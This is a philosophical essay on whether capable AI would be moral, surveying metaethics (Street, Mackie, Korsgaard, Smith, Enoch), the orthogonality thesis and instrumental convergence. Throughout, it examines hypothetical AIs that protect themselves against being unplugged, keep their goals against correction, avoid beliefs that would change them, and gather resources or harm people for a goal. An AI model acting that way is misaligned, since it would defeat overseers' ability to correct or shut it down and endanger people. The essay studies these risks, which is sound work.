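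Most readers will probably agree that choosing the Tuesday session is crazy, but someone on Street's side can accept that it looks crazy to us and still ask what mistake the man has made. In *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, Hallvard Lillehammer observes that arguing for external reasons from intuitions about cases fails to convince anyone who doesn't share those intuitions. The Tuesday case persuades more people than most, but it still relies on the reader sharing the intuition.

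A machine could have this preference, whatever we call it. Suppose a programmer tells a scheduling program to minimise the hours when a server is down but accidentally leaves Tuesdays out of the total. The program would choose ten hours of downtime on a Tuesday over one hour on a Wednesday, and it could be brilliant at finding such schedules. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an online essay, uses Parfit's example to question whether intelligence and goals can vary independently. Bostrom had already answered that he needn't decide whether the man in Parfit's example is irrational, because the man could still be superb at prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

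### A Caligula who makes no mistakes

Ancient writers portrayed the Roman emperor Caligula as a man who enjoyed torture. The philosopher Allan Gibbard asks us to imagine a Caligula whose values fit together perfectly. He knows what his victims feel, he reasons without error, and on full reflection he still thinks that hurting them for fun is the thing to do. Street accepts that such a person is possible and says he has conclusive reason to torture people, even though we may hate what he does.

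This follows from her account of reasons, Humean constructivism, on which something is a reason for you if the judgment that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of your other judgments about reasons. Suppose you think you must get to Rome immediately, and flying is in fact the only way to get there. If you're fully aware of both, you can't also think you have no reason at all to board a plane. Your judgments commit you to the flight even if you haven't learned that the trains are on strike. Caligula's judgments commit him to torture in the same way.

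Selim Berker, in a seminar handout titled *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), finds a gap between the last two stages, because your own judgments could commit you to having a reason without your actually having it. If you judge that your neighbour must get to Rome immediately, and flying is the only way, you are committed to thinking that he has a reason to board a plane. But he may have no reason to go to Rome, and your judgment can't give him one. Street needs an extra premise to explain why a person's judgments about himself create reasons when his judgments about other people don't. She says that an agent's deepest values are, in an important sense, who he is. Berker answers that this is itself a contestable claim about reasons, although she had said that her account assumed none.

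Realists can also doubt that coherence protects anyone from error. The mind that always expects the opposite of what Laplace's rule predicts can also be coherent, yet it is wrong about which machine will jam. Street's side can reply that the machine does jam, while nothing comparable happens to Caligula. He tortures people, enjoys it as he expected to, and never meets a surprise that he would count as evidence against his values. The difference is important, but it shows only that Caligula cannot detect his error, if he is making one.

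In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), Chappell says the importance of an actual disagreement depends partly on whether it is "non-ideal". For example, if a colleague who shares your values disagrees with you about euthanasia, one of you has probably made a slip, and it might be you. A perfectly coherent Caligula hasn't made that kind of slip. Realists knew before meeting him that such a view was possible, so meeting him shouldn't change their minds.

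Both sides expect Caligula to go on torturing people after hearing every argument. They disagree only about whether he would then be ignoring a reason.

### What Mackie found strange

Some realists also want moral truths that would have stopped Caligula if he had understood them. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) gives the classic argument against such truths, known as the argument from queerness.

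Mackie thought objective values would have to be like Plato's Form of the Good, which moves anyone who knows it. "To-be-pursuedness" would somehow be built into the thing itself. Nothing else we know of is like this. A red light stops drivers because they want to avoid a crash or a fine. A cliff edge is dangerous to everyone, but a man who wants to die can walk towards it knowing how far he will fall. Pain may come closest, since it is hard to feel severe pain and not want it to end. But it has this effect on the creature that feels it, because of how that creature works, and a guard can know that a prisoner is in pain without being troubled by it.

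Mackie added that we would need a special faculty to detect such values, unlike our ordinary ways of finding things out. He concluded that such values probably don't exist.

The part of the argument about motivation is persuasive, but only against realists who say that moral facts move everyone who grasps them. A realist can say that cruelty is wrong, and that its wrongness is a reason for the guard to stop, without claiming that moral facts have any power to motivate him. Mackie also objected that a fact that counts in favour of an action for everyone, whatever they care about, looks unlike anything in physics, and this objection does apply to such a realist.

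That complaint may prove too much. Rusted cables are a reason to believe that a bridge is unsafe, even for someone who would rather not know. Physics doesn't include this relation between evidence and belief either. If we reject every reason that holds regardless of what people want, then only people who want to believe the truth have a reason to accept Mackie's conclusion. Some philosophers accept this. Others think that if there can be reasons of this kind for beliefs, there can be for actions too.

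The modest realist's position isn't enough for people who hope that an AI will become good by learning what is right. They need that knowledge to have the motivating power that Mackie found impossible to believe in.

### What counts as internalism

Many philosophers call themselves internalists, but the word covers several claims, most of which wouldn't support this hope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes claims about when a person *has* a reason from claims about when she sincerely *judges* that she has one. Yudkowsky says that modern philosophers who call themselves moral internalists usually mean, roughly, that when I call an act right, part of what I claim is that it motivates me. Universalist moral internalism is the much stronger claim that whatever is right motivates everyone who understands it.

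The guard, who knows how the night will go and feels nothing, shows how far apart these are.

| View | What it implies about the guard |
| --- | --- |
| Williams's internalism about reasons | He has no reason to leave the blanket |
| Internalism about moral judgment | He doesn't sincerely judge that taking it is wrong |
| Universalist moral internalism | Either taking it isn't wrong, or he doesn't understand that it is |

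Internalism about moral judgment, the view that anyone who judges an act wrong has some motive not to do it, does not guarantee that an AI will be safe. If the view is right, an AI that judged murder wrong would have some motive not to commit it. But an AI with no such motive would not count as having made that judgment, however fluently it discussed the ethics of murder, and internalism leaves open which kind of AI we will get.

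Universalist moral internalism conflicts with the possibility of a clever paperclip maximizer, and Yudkowsky lists six responses. One is to believe that the reasoning about the maximizer contains a hidden flaw. That could be true, but somebody has to find it.

Two of the responses concern words. We could refuse to call the maximizer intelligent, even while it builds a shell of solar collectors around the sun. Or we could say that it doesn't truly understand goodness, although it predicts extremely accurately what people will say and think about it. Some philosophers have serious reasons for using "understand" in this demanding way. A person who has never felt grief may be missing something even if she can predict exactly how mourners behave. But lacking this understanding doesn't disrupt any of the maximizer's plans, so it shouldn't reassure a prisoner who wants to keep his bed.

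A bolder response is that the maximizer must have a defect that makes it less capable. This is a claim about what machines can do, so an experiment could in principle refute it. Armstrong's argument about connecting a simple AI to an oracle makes the claim hard to believe, since an oracle that answered questions accurately would make up for most defects.

Another response is nihilism, which keeps the demand that a true moral argument persuade everyone and rejects morality. The last option, which Yudkowsky recommends, is to drop the demand. Of the six, it seems to require us to give up the least, because we can still say that cruelty is wrong and that some people who know what it does to its victims don't care.

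### An AI that knew every moral truth

Suppose Parfit is right about reasons, and an AI has a complete and accurate list of them and their strengths. You ask whether it should take the prisoner's bed. It answers that the prisoner's suffering is a strong reason to leave the bed and that nothing outweighs it, but then it takes the bed anyway because it wants the steel for paperclips.

The AI hasn't contradicted itself. It used the list as it uses a table of melting points. The list might be valuable to it if better moral advice made people trust it with more steel. Justin Clarke-Doane, in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), treats the link between moral conclusions and action, which scientific conclusions lack, as something realists have to take into account. People usually take the step from conclusion to action without noticing it, but a machine may not take it at all.

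Yudkowsky thinks the AI doesn't even disagree with us about how much a life is worth, because it considers only the factual question of how many paperclips each plan would produce. Its existence therefore wouldn't support moral relativism, since ignoring a moral question isn't evidence that all answers to it are equally good.

So moral realism doesn't by itself make an AI safe, and rejecting it doesn't make one dangerous. An AI whose goal is to keep people from suffering will pursue that goal even if there are no moral truths.

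### If moral beliefs do motivate

The conclusion changes if some beliefs motivate anyone who holds them. *Superintelligence 9*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reproduces a passage in which the philosopher John Danaher calls this the motivating belief objection. Like the six-step argument for expecting superintelligent agents to be moral, it includes the claims that intelligence brings true moral beliefs and that these beliefs motivate. Bostrom has three replies, none of which is meant to rely on Hume's view of motivation.

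His first reply is that an agent could have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. Suppose an AI's belief that taking the bed is wrong motivates it as strongly as the prospect of making 5,000 paperclips. It will take a bed with enough steel for 20,000 and leave one with enough for 3,000. So an AI could hold the belief and still do terrible things, though the belief might make some difference to how it behaves.

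Danaher expects a staunch realist to answer that moral beliefs would overwhelm any other desire. Human experience counts against this. People can sincerely believe that they ought to visit a sick friend and still stay at home watching television, and Williams thought that any plausible link between belief and motive must leave room for such weakness of will. A commenter in the reading group complained that Bostrom's reply, that moral beliefs might motivate only weakly, is really Hume's view. If we can measure a motive's strength only against other motives, then saying that moral beliefs motivate weakly is almost the same as saying that they don't motivate. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's claim that he doesn't rely on Hume, but it doesn't make his reply false.

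The second reply is that high intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. Danaher first assumed that a better planner would have truer beliefs, but then noticed that this needn't hold in every subject. He compares this to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favors beliefs that help survival, whether or not they are true. Plantinga's argument is controversial, and an AI's builders will presumably want it to believe truths. But Bostrom needs only the possibility that an AI could plan well and still lack true beliefs in one subject.

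A reason could plausibly apply to an agent without moving it because the agent has no motive to learn about it. A paperclip maximizer needs to know about steel, and it needs to know what people call wrong, since angry people might shut down its factories. But it gains nothing by finding out whether those people are right. If it foresaw that a certain belief would make it give up paperclips, it would have a motive to avoid that belief, just as Gandhi would have a motive to refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Bostrom adds that an agent could plan perfectly and still lack a faculty needed to fully grasp moral facts, much as a colour-blind engineer could measure wavelengths without seeing red.

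This reply is less secure for an AI trained to seek the truth on every subject, including ethics, because such an AI might acquire moral beliefs whether or not they helped with its other goals. But the objector then has to say whether a moral belief must motivate whoever holds it. If it need not, an AI could acquire moral beliefs just by being good at finding truths, and we need an argument that those beliefs will motivate it. If it must, we need an argument that intelligence brings such beliefs. The six-step argument uses the first sense of "moral belief" to get from intelligence to true moral beliefs, but needs the second to get from those beliefs to goals.

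The third reply is that someone might build a powerful system with nothing like human beliefs and desires. Danaher found this hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as like a belief. This reply is the weakest of the three, because an agent chooses actions by their expected results and so must have something that predicts them. Still, its expectations might all be forecasts, with no place for a thought such as "this would be wrong". The third reply would then be a special case of the second.

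Danaher was inclined to accept some version of the motivating belief objection but still recommended proceeding "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true. That seems sensible. Taking care over an AI's goals wastes some effort if the AI would have become good anyway, but if designers rely on moral beliefs to motivate it and those beliefs don't, there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

### How a moral fact could reach a machine

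In his essays on realism and AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how moral facts could affect a physical mind. The question is especially pressing for a computer, because everything it does depends on its circuits, memory and inputs. If it read a library of philosophy and then stopped making paperclips, an engineer could in principle trace the change from one state of the machine to the next. Many realists think moral facts are not part of the natural world and don't cause anything. On that view, the engineer's explanation would be complete without the fact that turning people into paperclips is wrong.

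Realists can reply by pointing to arithmetic. The fact that 2 + 3 = 5 doesn't move electrons either, yet a pocket calculator displays the right answer because engineers arranged its circuits to match the steps of addition. They could check the result by counting. A machine might likewise arrive at moral truths without any contact with them, if something had arranged its reasoning to match.

But something would have to make an agent's conclusions match the moral truth. In humans, that would have to be natural selection and culture, which is where Street's evolutionary challenge comes in. In an AI, it would be the training that people give it, so the AI would depend on our standards exactly where some people hoped it could do without them. And since the calculator has the right answer without wanting anything, getting a machine's conclusions to match the moral truth would still leave its goals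 to be settled.

Other realists think that moral facts *are* natural facts, such as facts about suffering. They can answer Carlsmith easily, because suffering has effects that instruments can detect. An AI in charge of the prison could see on a thermal camera how cold the prisoner was and predict how he would feel by morning. It would then know the fact that makes taking the blanket wrong. But the guard knew that fact too, and whether the AI turned up the heating would depend on how it responded to such facts.

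## Whether being an agent commits one to moral reasons

Constitutivists hold that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. If moral norms are among these, the guard who takes the prisoner's blanket and the paperclip maximizer that takes his bed both violate norms they are committed to simply by acting. The argument wouldn't depend on agents having a special faculty for detecting moral facts, or a desire that only some of them have.

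Constitutivists usually compare agency to chess. Someone who moves the pieces wherever she likes, with no interest in checkmate, isn't playing chess, not even badly. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, says that constitutivists have to establish both that the norms of rationality and morality follow from what makes something an agent and that we can't help being agents.

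Being an agent does seem to commit one to at least one norm, which is to take the means to one's ends. Imagine a machine that supposedly wants paperclips. It knows it can't make any without wire, and it has a full reel beside it and nothing better to do, but it never touches the reel. After a while we would stop saying that it wants paperclips. Taking the means to one's ends is part of having ends, so every agent does it, at least roughly. But the paperclip maximizer does it superbly without being moral, so constitutivists still have to show that being an agent also commits one to moral reasons, such as those concerning the prisoner.

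### Gewirth's argument from purpose to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth made one of the most careful attempts in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Each step is supposed to be something that an agent must accept on pain of contradicting itself:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good, at least good enough to pursue.
3. I can't achieve purposes without freedom and well-being.
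4. So I must value my own freedom and well-being.
5. So I must hold that others ought not to take them from me, which is to claim a right to them. (Most critics reject this step.)
6. My ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
7. Every other agent has the same ground for claiming the same right.
8. So I must respect the freedom and well-being of every agent.

The later steps are harder to reject than they seem. A duke might object at step 6 that he has the right to freedom and well-being because he is a duke, so his servants don't have it. But he would need freedom and well-being to act just as much if he lost his title, so by his own reasoning he would still have to claim the right. His servants also need them to act, so the same reasoning applies to them.

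Step 5 moves from "I need this" to "others owe it to me". Gewirth defended this step by arguing that if I refused to take it, I would be accepting that other people may remove my freedom and well-being. But I have just agreed that I must have them, and I can't consistently think both that I must have something and that it is all right for me not to have it.

Critics answer that the two thoughts don't clash. Suppose two climbers are stranded near a summit with one full oxygen bottle, and each needs it to get down alive. The first climber can think "I must have that bottle" and grab it, while also thinking that her companion would do nothing wrong by grabbing it first, since he needs it just as badly. She can fight him for it without believing that he owes it to her. "Must" is relative to someone's purposes, just as Fred's judgment of the woman on the magazine cover is relative to an admirer.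 Step 4 therefore means "for my purposes, I must have freedom and well-being", but step 5 requires a "must" addressed to other people, whose purposes may be different.

Gewirth's defenders include Deryck Beyleveld, whose book *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991) answers objections to the argument one by one. A defender can say that the climber's attitude is hard to keep up, because most of us resent people who take what we need to live. But resentment is a human response, and the argument was supposed to work for any agent.

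The paperclip maximizer gets as far as step 4, because it needs to keep running and be free from interference to maximize the number of paperclips. But it values these only as means, so if it ran out of other metal, it would make paperclips from its own frame. It expects people to try to unplug it and takes precautions, as it does against rust, but it doesn't think that they ought not to unplug it. It might claim to have rights if that would delay them, but it can leave out step 5 without contradicting anything it believes.

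### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher at Harvard, starts from people's ability to step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, she argues, they rely on some conception of who they are. A nurse who wants to keep sleeping gets up when she hears a patient's bell, because she is a nurse and this is what nurses do. She could resign and stop having that reason, but on Korsgaard's view she couldn't give up every such identity and still have reasons to act.

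Korsgaard then asks why anyone needs an identity of this kind. She answers that we are reflective creatures who can't act without reasons. So a person who treats any of her particular reasons as good must also value her nature as a reflective agent, because that nature makes them reasons for her. Korsgaard follows Kant in calling this nature her "humanity", though the word would cover a reflective machine as well. If the nurse values her own humanity, Korsgaard argues, she has to value it in other people too.

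The last step depends on Korsgaard's claim that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. Her example is a student who turns up at a teacher's door wanting to talk. The teacher has to finish a letter and go home, so they look for another time, and each treats the other's reasons as something to take into account, not just as a fact about how the other is likely to behave. Similarly, someone who torments a stranger and hears "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" normally feels the force of the question.

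Both main steps are open to doubt. Something can give other things their value without being valuable itself. Thirst makes a glass of water worth having, but that doesn't make thirst worth having. So the nurse's reflective nature might be the source of her reasons without being something she must value. And the example of the student shows that people often share reasons, but not that they must. A card player who works out why her opponent is bluffing can use his reasons to win his money without sharing them.

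G. A. Cohen, in a commentary printed with Korsgaard's lectures, described a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When he feels tempted to spare someone, he steps back, remembers who he is and goes through with the killing. He reflects and has an identity that gives him reasons, so he seems to have everything Korsgaard requires. She replied that he has a kind of obligation to his code, but if he kept reflecting he would find that his identity as a human being requires him to give it up. Her reply succeeds only if her argument for valuing humanity in everyone does, and the Mafioso was supposed to test that argument.

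The paperclip maximizer may never start on this argument, because it asks which plan would produce the most paperclips, not whether their number is a reason for anything. Korsgaard could say that it is then an agent in the way that a spider is, and she may be right. If its builders instead gave it the habit of asking, before every decision, what makes its goal worth pursuing, it could answer that more paperclips are better than fewer. It would then be placing the value in the paperclips and treating its own capacity to choose them as a means of making them. It would reject the claim that it must value its own humanity, before the argument reached the humanity of other people.

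### Smith's ideal agents

Michael Smith earlier hoped that all fully informed agents would end up with the same desires, but he now uses a different argument. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) starts from an idea close to Williams's, that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if nobody could fault our reasoning. He then asks what a faultless agent would be like.

For Smith, an agent has the capacity to find out what the world is like and the capacity to realise its desires in it. An ideal agent has both capacities to the highest degree and has them robustly, which means that it doesn't succeed merely by luck and would still do well if circumstances were slightly worse.

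An agent's actions can make it less effective later. If a man gambles away his rent on Monday, he will get less of what he wants on Friday, and if he writes himself a misleading note, he will know less. If he avoids these things only because he doesn't feel like doing them, his success on Friday depends on how he happens to feel on Monday. Smith thinks that an ideal agent must therefore have two built-in desires, both held for their own sake: that it has the capacities to know things and get what it wants in future, and that it doesn't interfere with their use.

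Other agents can also disrupt an agent's plans. Suppose a neighbour has a hundred separate opportunities to wreck a plan, and each time there is a 99% chance that he happens not to want to. The plan's chance of surviving is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the neighbour's nature makes him want never to interfere, this danger disappears. Smith concludes that an ideal agent can exist only among other ideal agents, all of whom want every agent to have these capacities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

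People who fall short of the ideal have reason to do what their ideal counterparts would want them to do. This gives everyone three reasons: to help others have the capacities of an agent, not to interfere with their use of those capacities, and otherwise to do as they like. The first two are moral reasons, because they hold whatever one wants. Smith admits that they are vague. Extreme agony stops a person from acting and a faint ache doesn't, but there is no exact point between them where interference begins. When the three reasons conflict, the best option is the one whose mix of helping others, leaving them alone and pleasing oneself is most like the mix in a world of ideal agents.

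On this view, more beings are protected than on Kant's. Infants and many animals can learn about the world and get what they want, so we have reasons to help them and not to interfere with them, even though they have no such reasons themselves. By the same test, a paperclip maximizer would be protected, but only while it wasn't interfering with anyone else.

It is less clear whether the maximizer would have to reciprocate. As for the desires about its own future, it already looks after its later self, because that self will make paperclips. Smith would object that this care depends on what the maximizer happens to want, since an agent whose goal was to fail tomorrow would sabotage itself today. But that shows only that agents with certain odd goals are fragile. The maximizer's care for its future is as stable as its goal. It has no reason to want its capacities to survive a change of goal,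 because a future self that wanted to save ecosystems would use them for that instead of making paperclips.

The step to other agents has a further problem, because the maximizer's plans are safe if its neighbours don't want to interfere, whatever it wants itself. It would be best off with kind neighbours and no kindness of its own. Smith avoids this result by defining an ideal agent as one whose companions are also ideal, so either all of them have the desires or none of them is ideal. But an agent that cared only about its own security could settle for less than Smith's ideal, and could rely on strong walls and spare copies of itself where it couldn't rely on goodwill.

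Even if Smith's argument succeeds, it shows only that the guard *has* a reason to leave the blanket. The maximizer could work out that its ideal counterpart would want it to leave the prisoner his bed, and still take the bed, because being an ideal agent in Smith's sense isn't a way of getting paperclips.

### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, turned this kind of indifference into an objection to every form of constitutivism. He was willing to grant that action has some built-in aim and that norms follow from it, but he thought those norms would have authority only over those who had a reason to be agents in the first place. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains the point with a chess player in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct move, but the player ought to run. The rules of chess determine what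 she should do *if* she has a reason to be playing, but not whether she has one.

In her later work, Korsgaard says that in acting we constitute ourselves, pulling our impulses together into a single agent. Enoch imagined a creature very like an agent but without the aim of constituting itself, and called it a shmagent. When told that it can't count as an agent without this aim, the creature replies, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent", and asks why it should be an agent instead.

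J. David Velleman, a constitutivist who thinks that action aims at making sense to oneself, replied that the question is ambiguous. An agent who asks it is already weighing reasons and subject to whatever norms govern that activity. If the one who asks isn't an agent, it doesn't engage in practical reasoning and can't demand a reason for anything.

Ferrero develops the same reply. We can ask whether to play chess without already playing it, but we can't ask whether to act without already exercising agency, since asking for reasons and weighing them is something that agents do. Even a person considering suicide is looking for a good enough reason, and if he finds one he must go on acting until he has carried out his decision. There may be creatures that don't care at all about the standards of agency, but Ferrero thinks they raise no philosophical challenge. If one of them produced the sounds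 of the shmagent's speech, it would be like a parrot taught to recite it.

Constitutivists often sum this up by saying that agency is inescapable. Silverstein defends constitutivism but thinks that the word is a mistake, because we escape agency whenever we fall asleep. We can't leave it deliberately without performing one last action, but he argues that this doesn't make it inescapable, since he also can't leave his office without first doing something in it. He relies instead on the connection between agency and reasons. Asking what one has reason to do makes sense only from an agent's point of view.

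One of Enoch's two answers was that even if we can't avoid being agents, we might act half-heartedly, without accepting the aims of agency as our own. Ferrero replies that someone who goes through the motions of chess is pretending to play, but pretending is itself a full-blooded action, so nobody can merely pretend to be an agent.

The other, more interesting answer in *Shmagency revisited* (Enoch 2011) is that we shouldn't think of the sceptic as a person who needs a consistent position of their own. Suppose a philosopher argues in a paper that writing papers instead of books corrupts the intellect. Her position is awkward, but if her argument is good, everyone who writes papers has a problem. Likewise, showing that a shmagent couldn't consistently state its challenge does nothing to show that the norms of agency deserve our respect.

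Enoch is right about that, though the woman in his example has an argument against papers, while the shmagent only asks a question. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* goes further and maintains that agency could give agents genuine reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. Parenthood seems to work this way. A man may have had no good reason to become a father, but his daughter's hunger is still a reason for him to cook.

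Constitutivists can therefore probably survive Enoch's objection, but their best replies do little to restrain a paperclip maximizer. For Ferrero, an agent responds to its appreciation of reasons and takes part in asking for them and giving them. The maximizer may not be an agent in that sense, and he could then treat it like the parrot, as no challenge to his theory. But unlike the parrot, it could still take the prisoner's bed. Ferrero also sees no basis for expecting creatures indifferent to the standards of agency to behave much like agents for long. The maximizer, however, would behave like one in every respect that helps it make paperclips, including negotiating, keeping records and giving plausible reasons when asked.

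The maximizer easily meets less demanding standards of agency, such as Velleman's, because it understands that it bends wire in order to get the paperclips it wants. Every version of constitutivism faces the same dilemma. If constitutivists require little of an agent, any AI that can plan will qualify, but hardly any morality follows. If they require enough for morality to follow, they have to show that a capable AI would be that kind of agent, and their arguments so far have not shown this.

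### Impartial reasoners

Some philosophers think the ability to reason is what connects agents with morality. Peter Singer, the utilitarian, has suggested that if highly developed reasoners are better able to take an impartial view, we have some reason to expect superintelligent beings to do the most good they can, even if we make no special effort to bring this about. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he compared reasoning to an escalator, which can carry us further than we meant to go when we stepped on. In his account, people first argued to defend their own interests to others in their group. They had to appeal to considerations that the others could accept, and then found it hard to explain why those considerations should apply only within the group. My pain matters to me as yours does to you, and from a point of view that favours neither of us, it is hard to see why mine should count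 for more.

This plausibly explains how some people came to oppose slavery or cruelty to animals, but those people already cared about someone's welfare, usually their own, before they began to reason. Impartiality then required them to give everyone's welfare the same weight. The paperclip maximizer already does this, because it gives everyone's welfare, including its own, a weight of zero. It doesn't favour itself, its friends or its nation, and it values a rival's paperclips as much as its own, so it has no partiality to correct.

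Singer's teacher R. M. Hare tried to close the gap by arguing, as Smith recounts, that anyone who vividly imagined being each person affected by an action would come to prefer whatever best satisfied all their preferences. He first allowed for two exceptions: the fanatic, who did this and still preferred something else, and the amoralist, who ended up with no preference that covered everyone. Later he tried to rule out the fanatic with the principle that if I know how strongly I would want something in your situation, then I now want it just as strongly for the case in which I am in your situation.

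Few philosophers accepted that this is true by definition, and the maximizer shows why. It knows that in the prisoner's place, with the prisoner's mind, it would want the bed very much, but it uses this knowledge to predict how hard he will hold on to it. An AI that felt pain might find Hare's exercise more compelling because it would already want its own suffering to stop, but it would still have to get from there to wanting everyone's suffering to stop.

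### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard case that AI could wipe out humanity as an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, like ours but greater, and in the second it means only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a goal that somebody else has set. If they are right, the two premises don't establish that AI could wipe out humanity.

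Müller and Cannon ask why we can't use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. A machine with purely instrumental intelligence might be unbeatable at chess, but it would know nothing beyond the board, so it would be harmless. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its power supply and its opponent's weaknesses. People often think beyond a game like this. An adult playing chess against a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. If a machine can also think beyond the game, they see no reason for it to stop before it asks whether winning is worth so much.

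They illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. Those who fear such a machine assume that some thoughts are open to it:

- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- It could bribe its opponent to lose, and rob a bank for the money.
- Killing all humans would improve its chances.

They also have to assume that other thoughts are closed to it:

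- Stabbing a human hurts them and should therefore be avoided.
- Some things are more important than winning at Go.
- Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones.

To Müller and Cannon, the line between the two groups looks arbitrary.

It looks less so when we split up the second group. It is a fact that stabbing hurts, and the machine could hardly predict its opponents without knowing it. But it may not act on the further claim that stabbing should therefore be avoided. It might well accept that consistent goals are better, since a player with inconsistent goals wastes effort undoing its own work. It can also consider the claim that some things matter more than Go, know that most people agree, and still choose moves by their effect on its chances of winning. The machine can consider any thought, as long as some of those thoughts don't change what it does.

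The examples of stepping back don't show otherwise. The adult lets the child win because she already cares about the child's enjoyment. In another of Müller and Cannon's examples, a general who gives up one battle to win the war is choosing a better means to an end she already had. A wider view shows people more means and reminds them of other ends they have. A machine with only one final goal would have no others to be reminded of. Häggström was replying to Müller and Cannon on this point when he described the maximizer that considered switching to ecosystems and counted the paperclips it would lose.

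Müller and Cannon are more convincing when they say that people sometimes revise even their deepest goals, and that a machine that thought as we do might do so too. So it is a mistake to assume that every advanced AI would resemble a paperclip maximizer. But the orthogonality thesis says only that capable agents with almost any goal are possible, and an agent can examine its goal and keep it, as Gandhi did when he refused the pill. Müller and Cannon also consider the suggestion that a machine might see what is right but have no motive to do it. They answer that defenders of this suggestion would have to show that such a machine is possible and dangerous, and would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis. That may be so, but the machine would be no less dangerous if it were built.

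Refusing to call the machine intelligent would not make it less dangerous. Müller and Cannon largely concede this at the end of their paper, where they say that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, though they deny that a general superintelligence would be the cause.

A broad definition can still help people decide what to build. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, say that a machine that finds brilliant means to pointless ends isn't really intelligent, and that making one isn't necessarily progress. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that machines should stay uncertain about what people want and keep trying to find out, so that they have an incentive to ask us or to let us switch them off. Because people sometimes want bad things, Wright and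 Sparks also want machines to respond to good reasons for adopting one end instead of another. They don't ask for autonomy in Kant's sense, which they think machines may never achieve.

This would fail as a prediction about what clever machines will do, for the same reasons as the arguments above. If it is instead a proposal for what engineers should aim at, they would have to build responsiveness to reasons into the machine and decide which considerations it should respond to, and how strongly.

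## Goals that many agents may come to share without being persuaded

Agents could also end up wanting the same things without anyone persuading them, as babies want milk without hearing an argument for it. Someone who expects this to happen with AIs could mean any of these claims:

- Every possible agent has a certain goal.
- Most of the agents that are likely to arise have it.
- Most agents find the same things useful, whatever their goals are.

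A single exception refutes a claim about every possible agent, and a paperclip maximizer would be an exception to nearly any goal we might propose. But it wouldn't refute a claim about what most agents will want. To judge that kind of claim, we have to ask where agents come from and what very different goals have in common.

### Different goals, same means

In the 2012 paper that set out the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom also argued that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same means. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. He defined a means as convergent if it makes success more likely for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. For example, hardly anyone cares about tax returns for their own sake, but people with very different lives file them because the trouble they would face for not filing would interfere with almost anything they wanted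 to do.

Bostrom's AI that calculates the digits of pi will calculate more of them if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to protect itself even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to keep its goal, as Gandhi had a reason to refuse the pill. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would also help it calculate more digits.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. A program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, as long as one of them keeps the goal. An agent with a reliable adviser may have little use for more intelligence of its own. The larva of a sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

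A goal that sounds modest might still lead an agent to gather resources without limit. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them in a minute, but it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly. If it is 99.9% sure and another check would make it 99.99% sure, it has a reason to check again. It will keep building equipment for further checks unless checking has some downside for it or it would rather do something else.

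Agents that want the same means can become rivals. Suppose a power station produces 100 units of energy a day. With each unit, the paperclip maximizer can make 1,000 paperclips or the pi calculator can work out a million new digits. Each wants all 100 units. If the maximizer gets 60, it makes 60,000 paperclips, and the pi calculator works out 40 million digits instead of 100 million. The pi calculator gives no weight to the fact that energy makes paperclips. Kant joked that Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V were in this kind of harmony because they both wanted Milan.

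As with the maximizer and the minimizer, two agents can share a means without sharing a reason. "This would get you more energy" might motivate both agents, but each would use the energy for a different goal.

### Useful things that agents don't pursue

Agents don't always pursue what would be useful to them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values his time more. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that he could use the money from a bank robbery but also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI with several goals might leave the power station alone for similar reasons. Thorstad adds that an argument for catastrophe has to show that AIs will want so much power that humanity would permanently lose its own, not just that they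 will want some.

Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis on an imaginary superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, treating them as if they were drawn at random. If the agent has two options with different consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is survival. The odds can change when an option leads to further choices. Suppose a robot can go through a door that leads only to room A, or down a corridor that leads to rooms B and C. If each room is equally likely to be its favourite, it will take the corridor two times out of three.

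Gallow finds a general bias towards options that leave more choices for later, as well as biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such. Staying switched on may leave an AI with more choices, depending on the situation.

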